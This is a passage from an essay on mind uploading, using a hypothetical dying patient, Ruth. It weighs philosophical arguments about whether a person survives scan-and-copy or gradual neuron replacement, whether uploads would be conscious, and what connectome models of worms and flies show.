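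Walker also has a practical argument for counting copies as the same person. If the law treated every replica as someone new, a murderer who expected to survive copying could kill a rival, step into the machine and come out legally innocent. This is a good reason for courts to hold copies responsible, but a weaker reason to believe that they are the same person, because a rule can be useful even if it isn't true.

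### Parfit's view that identity is not what matters

Parfit accepts that the traveller and his replica are two people, but he denies that this makes the traveller's situation nearly as bad as ordinary death.

His argument uses another operation. People have survived with only half a brain working, and a person would presumably survive if surgeons moved their whole brain into a new body. So someone should also be able to survive if surgeons moved half of their brain and destroyed the rest. Now suppose the surgeons put each half into a different body, and two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. The original cannot be both of them, since they could live on opposite sides of the world and forget each other, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Parfit says the best description is that the original is neither. But each of them has everything that would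 have counted as survival if the other operation had failed, so he argues that the success of both should not count as a failure.

Speaks (2018) gives a numerical example in *Personal identity and division*. If each half of your brain has a 60% chance of a successful transplant and the surgeons try only one, you have a 60% chance of surviving. If they try both, the chance that somebody wakes up rises to 84%, but the chance that exactly one person does is only 48%. Someone who cared about identity, and thought that a second person waking up would end it, should refuse the second operation, but almost anyone would ask for both.

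This is strong evidence that people do not care about having no rival. It does not show that they should accept an upload, because each patient in the example has half of the original brain and an upload has none of it. Parfit further argues that the brain matters only because it carries psychological continuity, so it should not matter if something else carries it instead. Taveira (2025) extends this reasoning in *From Carbon to Silicon*, arguing that a dying crash victim should choose an upload over a dangerous transplant of the whole brain. Someone who thinks a person is a living brain or organism will agree with Parfit about the spare copy but not accept his further argument.

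Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to his argument is to treat uploading as a kind of division. On Parfit's version, neither upload is Ruth, but on Monday she can look forward to both lives about as confidently as to her own. Having two successors might be slightly worse than having one, since they may love the same person or want to write the same book. It might also be slightly better, because they could pursue two careers.

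Brown objects that if psychological continuity is what matters, a million and one uploads should be better than a million, yet nobody would care about the extra one. But Parfit needs to claim only that having one psychologically continuous successor is about as good as surviving, not that having more is always better.

A more serious problem is that the comparison also makes ordinary survival look worse. In *A Response* (1987), Parfit says that if replication is about as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than destruction and replication, and we should fear tomorrow's pain no more than a replica's. Parfit found this hard to believe himself, and wrote that his old belief came back whenever he forgot the arguments. The view also raises a moral problem. If the traveller has committed a crime, his replica will protest that he did not exist at the time. Most people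 would side with the replica because they think some deeper fact connects a criminal to the crime. Parfit concludes that if no such fact exists, perhaps nobody ever deserves punishment.

Gäb thinks that such a fact may exist. If someone linked two people's brains so that they had exactly the same experiences, each person's experiences would still be their own. Nobody has a theory of what makes an experience belong to a particular person, so nobody can say whether an upload's experiences would belong to the original person. Parfit holds that there is no evidence for anything beyond the physical and psychological connections. He is right about the evidence, but its absence does not settle the matter, because an upload would claim to be Ruth whether or not such a fact existed. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone in Ruth's position. Gäb advises that a dying person should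 probably accept the upload, since they have nothing to lose.

### The days after the scan

Ruth ends a long quarrel with her sister on Wednesday, but both uploads are still angry on Saturday. They were made from a scan taken on Monday, so they don't remember the four days in between, whichever theory of identity is correct.

Parfit compares this kind of loss to taking a sleeping pill that causes amnesia. Someone who takes it may stay awake for an hour but later remember nothing of the second half. During that half-hour they are on a short branch line, and must write down any decision in a letter, as if to somebody else. Parfit once found such a letter under his razor and did not remember writing it. People take these pills without terror, so Speaks suggests that the traveller's last days on Earth should not frighten him much more.

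The comparison works well when we look back from Saturday. Four days is a small loss in a life of seventy years, and an upload could recover from it as people recover from a concussion. If the scan were ten years old, the loss would be much greater, and Parfit can say so because psychological connections come in degrees. The comparison is weaker when we look ahead from Friday, because the person who takes the pill wakes up with the same brain and Ruth does not. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether that difference matters.

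The relation Parfit defines in *Reasons and Persons* may also connect the branches more closely than he intended. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that it holds across the branches as well as along them. If so, Ruth on Friday has what matters in survival through the uploads, even though they know nothing of her week. But then BioDave would also have it through DigiDave while both were alive, and could accept a painless death at any time. *The Tale Parfit Tells* (Read, 2015) challenges Parfit's conclusion with the film *The Prestige*, in which a magician copies himself at every performance and one of the two men drowns under the stage.

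The empty night between Friday and Saturday is less of a problem. *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (Carboncopies, 2019) argues that the belief that a break in the stream of consciousness ends a person lacks support and conflicts with real cases. Anyone who has had a general anaesthetic has had such a break. The four lost days are the part of Ruth's situation that technicians could most easily improve. Another scan on Friday morning would let both uploads remember making peace with her sister. If there is no time for one, she can leave a letter, as Parfit did.

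## Whether gradual replacement is safer than scanning

Ruth's uploads lack the last four days of her life because the technicians record her brain on Monday and she dies on Friday. The technicians can start two uploads because they can use the record more than once. Gradual replacement, in its usual form, avoids both problems because it involves no delay and produces no spare copy. One person stays awake and talking from the first neuron replaced to the last. Many people who would refuse a scan say they would accept this. They may be right if the speed of the change matters to survival and someone could carry out the procedure.

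### The procedure and what it would need

Chalmers describes a version called nanotransfer.

1. A microscopic device enters the brain and attaches itself to one neuron.
2. It monitors the signals that reach the neuron and the spikes that leave it, finds out which cells the neuron connects to, and builds a model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Once the model is accurate enough, the device takes over the neuron's role. It may leave the cell's receptors and output machinery in place and send the processing between them to an outside computer by radio.
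4. The device moves to another neuron and repeats the process.

Wiley and Koene (2016) point out in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that to finish in 100 days, devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second without a break. If each device needed a day to learn its neuron, about 860 million would have to be at work at any moment. Each would have to be much smaller than a cell body, which is typically 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, yet monitor thousands of synapses spread along the cell's branches.

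Heat is another constraint. A brain runs on about 20 watts, or a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron. If each device used a millionth of a watt, 86 billion of them would give off 86 kilowatts inside the skull, as much as 30 or 40 electric kettles. Moving the processing outside would reduce the heat but require a radio link that could carry a huge amount of data. A device that reports a spike must identify itself, which takes 37 bits when there are 86 billion devices. At an average of one spike a second per neuron, the devices would send out about 3 trillion bits every second, and the replies would have to arrive quickly enough to keep the brain's timing intact.

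The replacement must also keep learning. If each device reproduced only its neuron's present behaviour, the patient would become a little less able to form memories with every replacement. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield raised plasticity as an objection to uploading in general. Chalmers replied that a model can include the chemistry that lets neurons adapt, which adds detail but doesn't change the kind of task. He expected the task to be possible within centuries.

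The implants in human trials in 2025 and 2026 are far from gradual replacement. Neuralink's implant, which lets people with paralysis control a computer, has 1,024 electrodes, so giving every neuron one electrode would take 84 million implants. It records neurons but doesn't replace any. Cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators send current into whole groups of cells. The closest device to a replacement part is probably the artificial hippocampus that Theodore Berger's laboratory has been developing for people with severe memory loss (mentioned in Turner and Schneider, 2020, *Could You Merge With AI?*). It reads the activity of some neurons and stimulates others, but leaves the patient's own cells in place.

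The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed joining an artificial hemisphere to a living one through an artificial corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that links the two halves of the brain, so that one consciousness might extend across both. The Oxford Uehiro Centre says this might plausibly be achievable, but calls replacing individual neurons a remote prospect.

### Chalmers's argument from gradual uploading

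Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months, with each circuit doing exactly what the tissue it replaced did. He also uses gradual replacement to argue that uploads would be conscious, but here he assumes that Dave is conscious throughout and asks only whether the resulting person is still Dave.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's Dave.
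2. If that is true of every month, the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.
3. So the Dave of month 100, whose brain is entirely silicon, is the original Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, since if a is b and b is c, then a is c. Anyone who denies the first premise must say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person. Chalmers then makes the steps smaller, until the critic must say that replacing a single neuron can be fatal. Neurons die all the time, so on that view people might be dying in the course of ordinary life without noticing.

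A critic can reply that this is a slippery slope. Removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, but removing enough of them does. Similarly, Dave might survive to a large degree from each month to the next but hardly at all over 100 months. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and we do not think this gradually kills us. The comparison is imperfect, because normal turnover puts the same kinds of molecules back into living cells. People who think a person is a particular living brain can accept this turnover and still object to silicon. Turner and Schneider imagine a product called Merge that transfers a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. They argue that if a person is essentially their brain and body, the customer does not survive, however slow the transfer is.

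Chalmers next considers faster replacement. If Dave survives a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why one that takes hours should kill him. Replacing a few neurons at a time would leave him with a single, unbroken stream of consciousness, which Chalmers regards as extremely strong evidence that a person has survived. He applies the same reasoning to replacements that take minutes and then seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is replaced at once, which is close to a destructive scan, so if Dave survives that too, the optimists about scanning are right.

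Chalmers is less sure of this last step, because the case for a continuous stream of consciousness is weaker when large pieces of the brain change from one moment to the next. He thinks a pessimist's best reply is that the person survives because of the intermediate stages. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. But whether a ship is still the same one may be only a question about words, and whether Dave survives seems to be more than that.

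### Weber's selective optimism

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber develops the pessimist's reply into a theory. He argues that it is reasonable to think people can survive gradual replacement but not instant replacement or scan-and-copy.

Weber's argument depends on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state causes its later state. A tree has a scar today because it had the scar yesterday. Suppose one of Michelangelo's statues crumbles over the centuries, and someone collects all the original matter and puts it back exactly as it was. He says the result is a replica, because the restorer's work caused its shape, not the statue's own earlier state.

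Gradual replacement keeps immanent causation high because new parts have time to become established. Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. If one part is replaced per unit, 97 are established after ten units, and they are the main cause of the object's next state. The number falls to 85 at five parts per unit, 70 at ten, and zero if all 100 are replaced at once. Weber therefore argues that slow replacement turns one brain from biological to silicon, whereas instant replacement destroys a brain and supplies another.

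The difference between gradual replacement and scanning matters to survival only if a person needs to keep the same brain, or at least the same "mental hardware". Weber thinks this is arguably the standard view. He adds that some people who identify a person with an organism could agree with him, because the rest of the body stays alive while the brain changes. Parfit would disagree, since he thought any reliable cause of psychological continuity was enough.

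Each artificial neuron gets its settings by copying, whether the procedure takes a second or a decade, so nearly all of Ruth's memories would reach the silicon by being copied. Weber therefore has to say that the next step matters, when the copied part joins a brain that is still working.

### Two arguments that the methods stand or fall together

Wiley and Koene reject any distinction between the methods. They assume that every procedure produces the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, and then link scan-and-copy to gradual replacement in two steps.

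Wiley and Koene first compare scan-and-copy with replacing every neuron at once. Scan-and-copy may put the new brain across the room, while replacement keeps it inside the skull, but even replacement moves each neuron's work 0.01 to 0.1 millimetres, to the device beside it. If distance matters, either the person is lost at an exact distance or there is a range over which the result is partly the old person and partly a new one. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd. They make the same argument about speed, comparing instant replacement with slow replacement. With no evidence that distance or speed affects identity, they prefer the simpler theory that neither does.

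Weber replies that the same dilemma arises for trees and cars. If a garage replaces a car's faulty parts, the owner gets the same car back. If it throws every part away and assembles the same model from new ones, the owner gets a different car, even though nobody can say exactly how many new parts make the difference. Wiley and Koene object that everyone agrees the two ends of the range differ for a heap of sand, whereas for uploading that is in dispute. They are right that the heap comparison cannot prove there is a difference, though the lack of a sharp boundary doesn't rule one out.

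The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider also think that the two methods face the same problems, but they doubt that a person would survive either. They argue that a person who survived a scan would have to jump from the brain to the computer without passing through the space between, and that objects do not move like that. Wiley and Koene think minds have no location, so nothing has to move. Like Walker, they treat a person as a type that can have new tokens, and they conclude that both methods preserve the person.

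Chalmers agrees with Wiley and Koene about the jump in location, since a university can move to another town by decree without passing through the places in between. He also rejects Corabi and Schneider's claim that gradual uploading includes a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the new system begins. He argues that a working brain is there throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on.

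Corabi and Schneider also argue that if gradual uploading preserved a stream of consciousness, someone could upload the same person to two places. Chalmers answers that the new parts have to work with the old brain at every stage. A backup that never affects the brain is not part of that process, and two sets of parts that both control the brain would form one system. If the sets later separated, the person would have divided, which is a puzzle with or without uploading.

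Still, the devices have to learn how every neuron behaves, and technicians could save that information and build a second Ruth from it. Weber's theory at least implies that Ruth is the one whose neurons were replaced and that the other is a copy.

### From one neuron an hour to a whole brain in a second

Replacing a brain at one neuron an hour would take almost ten million years, so a procedure that finishes within a lifetime has to be much faster. The table applies Weber's model to a brain of 86 billion neurons. In the model, the share of established parts falls to 1 − k/T, where T is the length of the procedure and k is the time a new neuron takes to become established.

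| Length of procedure | Neurons replaced per second | Established share if k is 1 second | If k is 1 hour | If k is 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 million years | 0.0003 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 100 months | 330 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 100 days | 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.96% | 99% |
| 24 hours | 1 million | Over 99.99% | 96% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 24 million | 99.97% | 0% | 0% |
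| 1 minute | 1.4 billion | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 second | 86 billion | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Whether Ruth survives depends on k, which nobody knows. Weber says that artificial neurons become old parts by actively participating in the brain's work. If exchanging a few signals is enough, k might be about a second, and Ruth could survive a one-minute procedure. If a neuron has to help store new memories first, k might be hours or days, and even a 24-hour procedure could kill her. By this test, Watanabe's method might count as gradual even though it replaces half a brain at a time, provided the artificial hemisphere works alongside the living one for long enough before surgeons remove the living one.

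A defender of the distinction would do best to draw the line between a minute and a second. In a one-second procedure, many neurons would fire only once or twice, so the old and new parts would hardly interact. Wiley and Koene suspect that a cutoff in distance would only reflect the scale at which humans live, and they ask where much larger or smaller aliens would put it. A cutoff in speed is less open to this objection because it depends on how fast brains send signals, which the aliens could measure too. The philosopher Barry Dainton gives a reason to care about this cutoff. He holds that a person lasts as long as there is a stream of consciousness or the capacity for one, which gradual uploading preserves and destructive uploading does not. But someone who doubts that survival depends on such a stream will think the two procedures differ only in how the new brain is built.

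### Going slowly in practice

The practical case for going slowly is that the patient can be checked after each step, and this holds wherever the line falls. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology think tank, would want time after each replacement to see whether his identity was intact. IEET's *How Many Methods of Mind-Uploading?* also favours gradual replacement, partly because it allows constant checking. If Ruth lost her memory of her sister's wedding after the first 1% was replaced, the surgeons could stop, whereas a destructive scan would leave no patient to save. The checks would find faults in the devices but not a loss of identity, because with perfect replacements she would say she was still Ruth whether or not she was. They might also miss a slow change in her character, since her family would be comparing her with how she was last week.

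Gradual replacement is the safer choice for preserving identity. Ruth survives both methods if Wiley and Koene are right, and may survive neither if Corabi and Schneider are right. Weber and Dainton think only the gradual method could work, and none of the six thinks only scanning could. But gradual replacement needs a living patient and technology that may come much later than scanning. To finish between Monday and Friday, the devices would have to replace about 250,000 of Ruth's neurons every second. If she had her brain preserved to wait for the technology, someone would have to revive it before the first device could start learning.

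## The case that an upload would be unconscious or someone else

The discussion of Ruth's prospects has so far assumed that her uploads would be conscious. If no computer can be conscious, the choice of method makes no difference to her. Surgeons could replace her neurons over a century and still produce a machine that talks fondly about her sister but feels nothing. Other sceptics accept that an upload might have experiences, but think those experiences would belong to somebody new. The philosopher Huaping Wang argues that if the upload is unconscious, continuing it is pointless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness is "its" and not "mine".

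### Whether a computer could be conscious

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against thinking machines, which Agar (2011) retells in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. Searle imagines himself in a locked room with an enormous rule book in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, which he sees only as squiggles, and he looks up which squiggles to write in return. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle thinks computers don't understand either, because they too only manipulate symbols by rule. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle's readers imagine being the machinery, whereas readers of Ned Block's earlier story, about a whole nation organised to work like a mind, judge the system from outside.

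But Searle is only one part of the Chinese room, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. An emulation is also much more like a brain than a rule book is. Searle anticipated this and imagined a man opening and closing water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's synapses, with still no understanding anywhere. It is hard to see how pipes could understand anything, but Chalmers says nobody knows how neurons produce experience either, and that explaining it is as hard for neurons as for silicon.

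The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objects that a simulation can match a process step by step and still lack what matters about it. A computer model of photosynthesis, for example, makes no food. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but argues that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts are organised. The question is whether consciousness also depends only on organisation.

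Pigliucci suspects that the brain's material matters. Neurons grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemicals, and he thinks only experiment can show whether silicon parts could do all this well enough. IEET reports his argument with some sympathy, since nobody knows which features of the brain a functional isomorph must reproduce. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers to build one soon, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

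A more specific objection comes from integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole, not on the program it runs. The neuroscientist Christof Koch uses the theory against uploading, according to Last Minute Lecture's *The Future of Consciousness*. An ordinary computer's circuits are connected quite unlike a brain's, even when it runs a perfect emulation of one. The best reply is to change the hardware, since a machine whose physical parts influence one another as neurons do could be conscious even by this theory. Oddly, though, during gradual replacement Ruth might stay conscious if the artificial neurons did their work inside her skull and lose consciousness if they sent it to an ordinary computer by radio, although she would behave identically in both cases.

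Biological theorists also disagree about whether experiences are brain states or are produced by them. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) argues that the claim that matters for machines is weaker than either view. It says only that, in our world, having experiences requires having biological states. Brain research may have trouble testing this claim. If scientists found a pattern of neural activity that always accompanied human consciousness, the finding would fit a functionalist theory equally well, because the functional organisation that activity carries out would always be present too.

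### The fading-qualia argument

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, qualia. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle that two systems with the same detailed causal organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. He supports it with gradual replacement. Applied to Ruth, the argument goes like this:

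1. Each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, so Ruth behaves as she always has. If someone asks, she says her curtains look red.
2. Suppose the finished silicon brain has no experiences. Then her experience either vanished at one replacement or faded over many.
3. If it vanished at one, the surgeons could split that replacement into ten smaller ones. Either her experience fades over the ten, or one of them ends it, and they can split that one too. Eventually the sceptic must accept fading or say that one neuron, or a piece of one, separated a full conscious life from nothing.
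4. If it faded, then at some stage Ruth perhaps saw only in black and white while believing that she saw red. She would be conscious and reasoning normally, yet badly wrong about her own experience.
5. Sudden loss and unnoticed fading are both very implausible, so her experience most likely stays throughout.

Biological theorists will usually reject the judgement in step 5 that unnoticed fading is implausible. Agar explains how it might happen. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. Ruth's implants would supply every answer on time, so she would never fail and would not notice the loss. Sceptics can add that anyone who doubts the finished machine's reports of its experiences has little reason to trust the half-finished machine's reports.

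The comparison with Alzheimer's is weaker than the sceptic needs, because the disease also damages the patient's judgement, while Ruth's reasoning works as well as ever. No malfunction would explain her mistake. Anyone who accepts that this can happen must also accept that their own colour vision could have faded last year without their knowing. That is hard to accept but not contradictory, so the argument makes machine consciousness more likely without proving it.

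There are two other ways to resist the fading qualia argument. Mogensen, in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, grants that it may be the strongest argument of its kind but resists it by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure. If so, experience might end without a sharp last moment and without first losing its qualities one by one. Pigliucci's doubts apply to step 1. Chalmers openly assumes that perfect replacements for neurons are possible, but if some part of a neuron's behaviour cannot be computed, no program could replace it perfectly.

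Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, hardly anyone will seriously believe that they lack consciousness. He is probably right about what people will believe. Agar replies that a machine's ability to convince people is like a subprime lender's assurances, and that neither is a reliable guide to the truth.

Agar also worries that an upload that thought a million times faster than a brain might have no thoughts that lasted long enough for it to experience them. The mental work people do fastest, such as judging the flight of a tennis ball, is unconscious. Agar notes that the upload's owner could run it more slowly, though that would remove much of the reason for switching to electronics.

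### Mandelbaum's upload that wants nothing

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, asks what would be missing from an upload that copied only the connectome. The answer depends on the theory of consciousness. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to reasoning, speech and other processes. Both theories are functionalist and allow for conscious uploads. Mandelbaum also considers a third, biological theory, which Block defends.

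Some of Block's evidence comes from a memory experiment. Subjects briefly see three rows of four letters and can name only three or four of the twelve. But if a cue then picks out any one row, they can name three or four letters from that row. Block concludes that they experienced all twelve letters but could access only a few, so experience must be something more than availability. Other researchers dispute this. Even if Block is right, the extra ingredient could also be functional, such as a very brief visual store, which a computer could have too.

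Mandelbaum's chemical evidence is harder to answer. A drug can make someone calm, excited or delusional within minutes, probably without changing any connections between neurons. If so, two people with the same wiring diagram, or connectome, could feel quite different, so the connectome does not determine experience. Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological theory is true, but he thinks functionalists can answer this objection only by including processes below the level of the neuron, which would mean an upload had to copy much more detail.

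He then argues that an upload without feelings might not do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing. It might also lack beliefs, if a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. An energetic person who uploaded in the hope of immortality might become a "sickly sloth", and people hoping for a tireless digital workforce would get "giant calculators" that they could neither motivate nor understand.

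The economist Robin Hanson replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that an emulation by definition responds to inputs as the original brain would, so it would turn up for work and respond to praise and pay. Employers and armies already don't know whether the motives of their staff and soldiers are real. On brain chemistry, Hanson says that in more than thirty years of such discussions, nearly everyone has expected to need more than the wiring. A reader who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that Hanson had missed the point. Mandelbaum's sloth behaves differently from the original, so it isn't an emulation in Hanson's sense.

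The reader is right about what Mandelbaum meant, but Hanson's answer still counts against the wider conclusion. If technicians leave out something that drives behaviour, the upload will act strangely, and they can look for the fault. Once they have restored everything that affects behaviour, the upload will act as if it wants things, whether or not it feels anything. That would satisfy an employer but not Ruth, who wants to know whether she will feel anything on Saturday. Hanson concedes that nobody can yet say what evidence would settle that question.

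### Persons as organisms

Even if the upload is conscious, it is not Ruth according to biological theories of identity, which identify her with a living organism or a particular brain.

Olson's main argument that people are organisms starts with the human animal sitting in your chair. It has a working brain, so presumably it is thinking. If you are something other than that animal, there are two thinkers in the chair, and you can't tell which of them you are. It is simpler to say that you are the animal. Animals don't move into computers. A program that behaved exactly like Ruth's cat would not be the cat, and for the same reason nothing that happens in a computer could be Ruth. The fading-qualia argument doesn't address this objection because it concerns only whether the upload has experiences. The argument from nondestructive uploading, which Pigliucci also uses, is a separate argument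 for the same conclusion.

The usual reply to the view that a person is an organism is a thought experiment in which surgeons move Ruth's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does her thinking, into a donor's body. They leave her brainstem behind to keep the old body breathing. The patient who wakes up remembers Ruth's life and asks for her sister. Most people would call that patient Ruth, but the original organism is still lying unconscious in the other bed. Olson accepts that Ruth has stayed behind. Few people can believe this, which is the main reason to doubt that a person is an organism.

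Someone who thinks a person is a brain can agree that Ruth moved, since the tissue that matters went with her. They then have to answer Parfit's challenge to explain why the tissue matters apart from the thinking it does. They might answer that taking over a thing's work is different from becoming it. When an understudy replaces an actor, the play continues, but the understudy has not become that actor. This is a fair description of a scan, but it assumes that a person is like the actor, which anyone who thinks a person is more like the play would dispute.

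### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 academic philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. About 1,000 of them answered a question on whether a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital emulation. The table gives the shares who accepted or leaned towards each answer, along with the results for the question on teletransportation.

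| Procedure | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransportation, with new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about teletransportation, which produces a living copy. This suggests that some of them mind losing the biology more than losing the original matter. Yet only 19.1% favoured a biological theory of identity, compared with 43.7% for a psychological theory. Doubts about machine consciousness may also explain part of the difference, since 67.1% thought that Searle's room does not understand Chinese and 26.8% rejected the idea that any future AI systems will be conscious. The survey did not record people's reasons or specify whether the replacement was gradual. The uploading question was also optional for most participants, so people interested in the subject may have answered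 it more often.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks disagreement on this scale should affect what people do, even if they are confident that the sceptics are wrong. His argument, which he calls Searle's Wager, applies to uploading that destroys the brain. If you refuse, you live on in your body whether or not computers can be conscious. If you upload, you gain abilities no brain could have if computers can be conscious, but you die if they can't. Agar imagines someone who is 80% sure that computers can think, and says the remaining 20% doubt is enough to make uploading irrational.

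Agar first suggested that any chance of death above zero was enough reason not to upload. Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, objected that many ordinary actions also carry some risk of death, and IEET gives crossing the road as an example. Agar then conceded that the size of the risk matters, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). He still thinks the risk is too high, because equally well-informed people reject machine consciousness and nobody can check who is right without uploading first.

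Whether 20% is too high depends on what the person stands to gain. In the table, death is worth 0 and a long, healthy biological life is worth 100. The other values are invented to show how the wager works. The 27.5% column uses the share of philosophers who chose survival, which is a useful low figure, though not really a probability.

| Person deciding | Value of refusing | Value if uploading works | Expected value at 80% | Expected value at 27.5% | Chance needed to break even |
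|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with a little to gain | 100 | 110 | 88 | 30 | 91% |
| Healthy, with a lot to gain | 100 | 200 | 160 | 55 | 50% |
| Dying within months | 2 | 110 | 88 | 30 | 2% |

At 80%, the wager works only in the first row, so Agar needs to show that the gain is small. He compares two lottery tickets, one with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Each is worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first because a million dollars buys most of what they want. He expects biological enhancement to give people long lives, good health and sharper minds, and thinks they have few desires that only uploading could satisfy. A vastly more intelligent version of you might also stop caring about your children. Levy replies that people who already have those enhancements may see the further gain differently, as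 a millionaire does with more money.

Agar admits that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. He thinks such cases will be rare, because he expects medicine to defeat ageing before anyone can upload a brain. But Philosophical Disquisitions points out that this forecast doesn't help a patient who has only one of the two technologies. Ruth has even less to lose than the person in the last row, since her scan is harmless and she keeps her remaining days either way.

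The table assumes that no outcome is worse than death. Suppose the dying person has a 70% chance of a good life as an upload, a 20% chance of nothing, and a 10% chance of waking as somebody's captive, which she values at −1,000. The expected value of uploading falls to −23, so she should refuse.

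## How much of a brain must be copied: evidence from worms, flies and mice

Every judgement about Ruth so far has assumed that Monday's scan captured everything relevant to her mind, but nobody knows what that would take. Sebastian Seung's slogan "I am my connectome", which Mineault (2026) quotes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, suggests that her wiring diagram would be enough. Other researchers think a copy would also need much of what the diagram leaves out, from synapse strengths to hormones, and perhaps a body. Most neuroscientists think long-term memories lie mainly in synapses and their strengths, but a working brain needs more than stored memories.

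Researchers can use small animals to test how much of a brain must be copied. They can build a model from the wiring alone, find out where it goes wrong, and add the missing details one at a time.

### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. The connectome contains about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly from one cell to the next. An ordinary computer can easily handle a network of this size, yet forty years later nobody has a model that does everything the worm does.

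One reason is that signals don't always travel along the mapped connections. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers switched on individual neurons with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals, many of them neuropeptides, that reach cells they share no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, some of which act within seconds, and no worm model includes them.

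The most complete model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, along with a body that has 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical source, as real worms do. The builders checked five model neurons against electrical recordings. They had no such measurements for the synapses, so they adjusted the synapses' strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. BAAIWorm therefore shows that the wiring can produce this movement with suitable synapse strengths, but not that the wiring determines those strengths.

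Worms are also less alike than their reputation suggests. Two of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections. Most of these differences may not matter for a model of a typical worm, but an upload of a particular worm has to account for them, since they may be what makes it that individual.

### Two models of the fly's brain

The FlyWire Consortium completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to model nearly the whole brain in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), and their model contains very little except the wiring.

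Each of its neurons adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total gets high enough. The voltage v of a neuron follows the equation

τ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

where v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, τ is 20 milliseconds, and g is recent input, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires and returns to rest. Its spike then changes g in each neuron it connects to by s × n × W. Here n is the number of synapses between the two cells, s is +1 if the sender excites and −1 if it inhibits, and W is the effect of a single synapse.

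Every neuron has the same constants and every synapse has the same W, which is the only number the researchers had to fit. They chose W so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then predicted which neurons would respond to tastes and touches, and the effects of silencing or activating particular cells. Experiments on flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. The researchers also learned from the model that one type of taste neuron suppresses feeding.

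This is the best evidence that wiring alone can predict a lot. But the tests covered feeding and grooming, in which a stimulus leads fairly directly to a movement. The researchers had also tuned W on the feeding circuit. The model leaves out gap junctions, hormones and learning, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the map, then trained the network to detect movement in film clips, which let them estimate how excitable each type of cell was and how strong its synapses were. After training, the model's cells showed preferences that biologists had already measured in real flies, such as responding to movement in only one direction. So knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some missing measurements. But the method requires a known task, and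 nobody could write down the task that Ruth's brain performs.

### Eon's virtual fly

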